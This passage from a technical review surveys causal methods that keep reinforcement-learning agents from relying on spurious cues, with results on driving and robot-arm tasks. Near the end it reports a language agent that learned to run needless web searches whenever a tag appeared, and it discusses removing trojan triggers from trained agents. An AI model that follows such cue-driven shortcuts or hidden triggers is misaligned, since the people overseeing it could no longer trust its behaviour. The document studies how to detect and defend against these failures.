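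1. Choose some of the steps and, in each one, a random part of the state.
2. Replace that part with its value from another stored state.
3. Use a learned causal model to predict the next state and reward.
4. Train the policy on the altered steps together with the unaltered ones.

The replacement for part i comes from the stored state with the highest value of

(difference in part i)² / (sum of squared differences in the other parts)

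This favours a state that differs a lot in the chosen part and little elsewhere. Suppose the current state has brightness 0.9, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5, and the algorithm has chosen to replace brightness:

| Stored state | Brightness | Traffic | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, same speed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.64 / 0.49 = 1.31 |
| Busy day | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.00 |
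| Empty night, low speed | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80 |

The first state is selected, so the altered state has brightness 0.1, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5. The agent now has an example of heavy traffic at night, which none of the recordings contained.

The recorded next state no longer fits, because it followed a bright scene. The causal model therefore predicts a new one. It processes each part of the state and action separately, then uses a grid of ones and zeros, G, to determine which inputs can influence which outputs. The driving task has 24 state values and 2 action values as inputs, and 24 state values and the reward as outputs, so G has 26 × 25 = 650 possible links. Training minimizes

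(error in next state)² + (error in reward)² + λ·(size of G)

where the last term discourages links that barely improve the prediction. If the model has no link from brightness to the movement of other cars, it will predict the same traffic in the dark as in daylight.

The swapping rule can't distinguish spurious cues from real causes, so it might move a robot's gripper but leave the cube it was holding in mid-air. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swaps sometimes break real causal relations and that this lowers performance. The algorithm also swaps parts at random instead of searching for the most damaging confounder, so the worst-case theory that motivates it doesn't guarantee its results.

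### Results in eight tasks

Each task has a normal version, used for training, and a shifted version that reverses a correlation or changes how others behave. The agents receive lists of 12 to 110 numbers, not images. Ding and colleagues compared RSC-SAC with plain SAC and six other methods:

- two that add random noise to states
- ATLA, which trains against an adversary that alters the agent's observations
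- DBC, which learns features meant to leave out irrelevant details
- a method that concentrates on uncertain transitions to reduce causal confusion
- a version of *MoCoDA* (2022), which recombines parts of recorded steps

In the table, 1 is the score of plain SAC in the normal version of the same task:

| Task | Training pattern | SAC, shifted | Best of the six, shifted | RSC-SAC, normal | RSC-SAC, shifted |
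|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Many cars by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Trucks slow, motorcycles fast | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians obey the traffic light | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Behavior | The other car drives aggressively | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red on the right | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
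| Wipe | Shape of the dirt matches a cube's position | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Door | Handle low when the door is near | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

Across the eight shifted tasks, RSC-SAC averaged 0.91 and plain SAC 0.40. Training with noise sometimes lowered scores. In Lift, the agent trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.31 after the shift, compared with 0.58 for plain SAC. RSC-SAC gave no protection against heavy noise. In Lift with added noise of standard deviation 0.1, RSC-SAC scored 0.44 and plain SAC 0.46.

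The shifted scores are harder to interpret in Behavior and Crossing, where the shift changes how another driver or a pedestrian acts. That could make the task easier or harder for any agent. A score from an agent trained in the shifted version would show how much room for improvement remained, but Ding and colleagues don't report one.

They also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time:

| Version | Behavior, shifted | Crossing, shifted |
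|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| No swaps | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| No causal graph | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| No model to predict the next state and reward | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Every part of the algorithm helped. Without the swaps, it still achieved about 60% of its full improvement over plain SAC in Behavior and 65% in Crossing, so much of the benefit in these two tasks seems to come from training on the predictions of a model with few causal links.

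Penalizing large weights in the first layer of plain SAC helped when the cue was irrelevant to the task, such as the cube's colour in Lift. It didn't help when both correlated features mattered, such as the positions of the cube and the plate in Stack. RSC-SAC worked well when it altered between 20% and 70% of the data. At 1% it behaved like plain SAC, and above 80% it did badly even in the normal tasks.

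### Recombining parts that did not interact

RSC-SAC has to predict what happens after each swap. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduces CoDA, which avoids this by swapping part of the state together with what happened to it next. CoDA relies on the fact that objects in a scene usually don't affect one another at a given moment, even if they sometimes collide.

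Suppose two balls can roll along a line. In one recorded step, the red ball rolls from 10 to 12 cm while the blue ball rests at 80 cm. In another, the red ball rests at 50 cm while the blue ball rolls from 30 to 27 cm. CoDA can combine the two movements into a new step in which the red ball rolls from 10 to 12 cm and the blue ball from 30 to 27 cm. If the blue ball had instead rolled from 13 to 10 cm, the balls would collide in the combined step, and CoDA would have to reject that step.

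The new step is valid if the swapped part and the rest don't influence each other in either recording or in the new combination, and if each part follows the same rules in all three. Pitis and colleagues explain the second condition with two rooms, one with an icy floor. A robot's movement on ice can't be combined with the dry floor of the other room, even if the floor never changes within a room.

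A network called a transformer learns to predict the next state, and CoDA uses its attention weights to estimate which parts of the state influence which. When the same network generated new steps directly, the agent learned poorly. Predicting whether two objects would interact was apparently easier than predicting exactly where they would go. Agents did better when the simulator supplied the true interactions, so CoDA's estimates were also imperfect.

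Recombination can multiply the data quickly, since 1,000 steps with two independent parts allow up to a million combinations. In a version of Pong with 25,000 recorded steps, adding three recombined steps for every real one raised the success rate from 13% to 41%. Adding steps generated by a set of predictive models raised it only to 18.5%. With 250,000 recorded steps, recombination raised the rate from 78% to 88%.

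These tests measured how much an agent could learn from limited data and didn't reverse a correlation to see whether the agent had learned a shortcut. The condition for a valid swap might even preserve some cues. In Atari Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle reacts to the ball, so a correct version of CoDA would preserve the correlation between them. RSC-SAC could break it, but only by creating scenes that the game would hardly ever produce.

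Ding and colleagues also tested *MoCoDA*, a successor to CoDA that generates new combinations with a learned model. It scored below plain SAC in five of the eight shifted tasks, but it also scored only 0.41 to 0.79 in the normal tasks, so its problem was broader than spurious cues. They gave it an approximate causal graph instead of the true one, which may partly explain the low scores.

### Keeping what predicts reward in every environment

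Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, compare several training environments, rather than creating new observations, and discard features whose relation to reward changes between environments.

A block Markov decision process has a hidden state and an observation that may contain irrelevant details. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the agent can in principle work out the state from the observation. The environments share the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards, but their observations look different, for example in background colour or camera angle.

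To test a set of features S, the linear version of the method finds the weights w that best predict the reward from S in each environment. The set passes if

w₁(S) = w₂(S) = … = w_N(S)

within statistical error. In the two-door room, suppose the lamp hangs over the prize door 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in another. The best prediction from the lamp differs between the two, so the lamp fails. The sliver always shows where the prize is, so it passes. If the lamp were right 90% of the time in both environments, this comparison would give no reason to reject it.

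An agent tries to maximize its return, so it needs to predict more than the immediate reward. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but their velocities determine what happens next. The method therefore looks for the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and so on. Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting features preserve the rewards and dynamics of every environment in the family. The proof requires, among other things, that each environment result from an intervention on a single variable.

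In a small test with three variables, x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂ from one step earlier and had no effect of its own, much like the dashboard brake light. After training in three environments, the method kept x₁ and x₂ and discarded x₃. Its predictions stayed accurate when the researchers set x₃ to new values. An ordinary linear predictor that gave x₃ a weight of 0.1 would be off by 100 if someone set x₃ to 1,000.

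The linear method has to search through many subsets of variables, and 20 variables already have about a million. For images, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a network to produce a representation of each observation that can be used to predict rewards and future observations. They trained a second network to identify the environment from this representation, and trained the first to prevent that identification. Gerigk and colleagues later used similar adversarial training for task scrubbing.

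After training on two background colours, this version predicted the movements of a simulated running robot on new backgrounds better than a model trained on the combined data. With only one training background, it did poorly because it had no second background for comparison. It also helped a CartPole agent whose input included a misleading copy of the state, multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. When the camera angle changed for a copied policy, its errors grew, but more slowly than those of the alternatives.

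Ding and colleagues didn't test this method, but DBC is based on a related idea called bisimulation. It treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states, so changing the wallpaper shouldn't matter to a robot washing dishes. DBC scored between 0.01 and 0.31 on the normal robot-arm tasks, so its low scores after the shift are weak evidence about spurious cues. The implementation may partly explain these scores. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) reports that DBC scored below SAC in all eight control tasks listed, while a normalized version beat SAC in five.

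### Features that cannot be separated

RSC-SAC can replace brightness because brightness is a separate number in its input. In a camera image, brightness affects nearly every pixel, so swapping one pixel would be useless. Some studies design their experiments to avoid this problem. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a CartPole agent that had 4 relevant inputs and 8 spurious ones. Its designers gave the policy only the 4 relevant inputs, which works only if someone already knows which inputs are relevant.

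Ding and colleagues suggest using generative models to separate the features of an image. Many methods for doing this assume the features are independent, but a spurious cue is by definition correlated with a relevant feature. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) reduce only the dependence between features that remains after conditioning on other information. Their method improved performance in continuous control tasks when correlations changed.

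In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested DILL, their method for separating a robot's task from its viewing conditions, under changes in camera, lighting, background and sensor noise. It had the highest average success rate among models that received the same inputs.

An experiment in *Do-JEPA* (2026) shows why separating task-relevant features from spurious ones remains difficult. The agent had to push a block in a scene whose patterned border never affected the physics. In training, the pattern had a correlation of 0.95 with the agent's contact and action, and the test reversed this correlation. The network's internal features encoded the block's position, which a simple readout could recover to within about 5 pixels. But changing the border altered those features about three times as much as one step of physics did.

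*Do-JEPA* trains on pairs of futures that start from the same saved state, one with the real action and one with no action. Changing only the action takes care, even in a simulator. In a simpler version of the task, the researchers first restored the objects' positions but not the simulator's record of their contacts, and replays came out differently.

### Wrong models and missing causes

A counterfactual observation is useful only if the model predicts its consequences accurately. If the model in RSC-SAC wrongly links brightness to traffic, its predictions will recreate the spurious correlation. CoDA can make a similar mistake by combining two objects that would have collided.

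In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) detect interactions more directly, by asking whether an object would have moved differently if another had been absent. They train a model on episodes with different sets of objects, then compare its predictions with and without each object. Using the results to choose which experience to learn from made training up to four times as efficient. The main version of the method needs data in which objects are sometimes missing, and the researchers again measured efficiency and did not measure reliance on shortcuts.

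For robot arms, *WhatIf* (2026) proposes training one model on ordinary recordings and another on pairs of real and counterfactual recordings. Comparing the two would show how much a model gains from seeing the results of interventions actually carried out in a simulator. Such results are expensive to obtain outside a simulator.

The decision process may also leave out a confounder. *BECAUSE* (2024) points out that Ding and colleagues model only some of the possible kinds of confounding. In recorded data, for instance, a driver may have braked because of something the agent never sees, so a hidden cause also connects the state to the action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more general process in which hidden causes can also distort the apparent relation between actions and rewards.

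*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the case where demonstrators knew more than the agent. Its method trains on pessimistic predictions of what would have happened after other actions, and it did better than methods that ignore confounding. The tests so far cover only maze-like tasks. *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a network that reconstructs the previous state and action to correct for hidden influences. The paper calls this a "backdoor" adjustment, a term from causal inference that is unrelated to trojans.

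### Features that matter later

A feature with no effect on reward in training can matter later. If darkness never affected the training task, an agent that learned to ignore it would have no reason to slow down when darkness started to hide pedestrians. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways an agent's features can be wrong. They can include details that good decisions don't need, or be limited to details that merely correlated with success in training. Removing features fixes the first problem but can cause the second.

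Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection by keeping indirect causes of the reward. By contrast, *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a variable as replaceable if it has no direct causal link to the reward. Applied strictly to CartPole, this rule would make the velocities replaceable. RSC-SAC is less drastic because the policy still receives every feature and could learn to use an ignored feature again with further training. But none of these methods can identify a feature that will matter only under a reward the agent has never had.

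### Paired prompts for a language agent

Researchers can also use counterfactual observations to measure a shortcut, including one that isn't visual. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model that could search the web or run Python code. They used reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code. In each run, they added a cue to one kind of question, such as a tag that looked like a web index entry on every factual question.

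They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the tag and calculated

ΔSearch = (search rate with the cue) − (search rate without it)

On a set of school mathematics problems, the agent's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. The agent could search unnecessarily and still get the answer right, so its accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it), and a test of accuracy alone would have missed the shortcut.

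In other runs, the researchers added tags that suggested programming to the mathematics problems, but these tags had little effect on the use of Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, because the agent improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions during training but made little progress in mathematics, so it had no successful habit to connect with the tag. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming tags on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. However, the agent had only two tools, which makes it hard to separate competence from other differences between searching and coding.

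The shortcut also depended on how reliable the cue was. With a different cue, an instruction about answer format, ΔSearch on the harder mathematics problems was 21.7 points when the cue always went with factual questions, 11.7 points when it did so 80% of the time, and zero at 70%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. This penalty cut ΔSearch to 0.3 points or less without lowering accuracy overall. It works here because the judge can recognize an unnecessary search from the question, without knowing the cue.

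### Whether these methods would remove a trojan

Researchers do not appear to have tested causal data augmentation or invariant prediction on trojaned agents, and these methods may not work without changes. In a tampered simulator, an accurate causal model would keep the link between the trigger and the reward, and RSC-SAC could then copy the trigger into more states. In a clean simulator, an artificial trigger never appears, and swapping recorded values is unlikely to produce it.

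Triggers made of ordinary objects might be easier to remove. CoDA could recombine the positions of moving blocks in clean data to create the trigger arrangement far more often than it occurs by chance. Training on this data with an untampered reward would then teach the agent to respond normally. Invariant prediction might also help a buyer who had simulators from two independent suppliers, because the link between the trigger and the reward would exist in only one.
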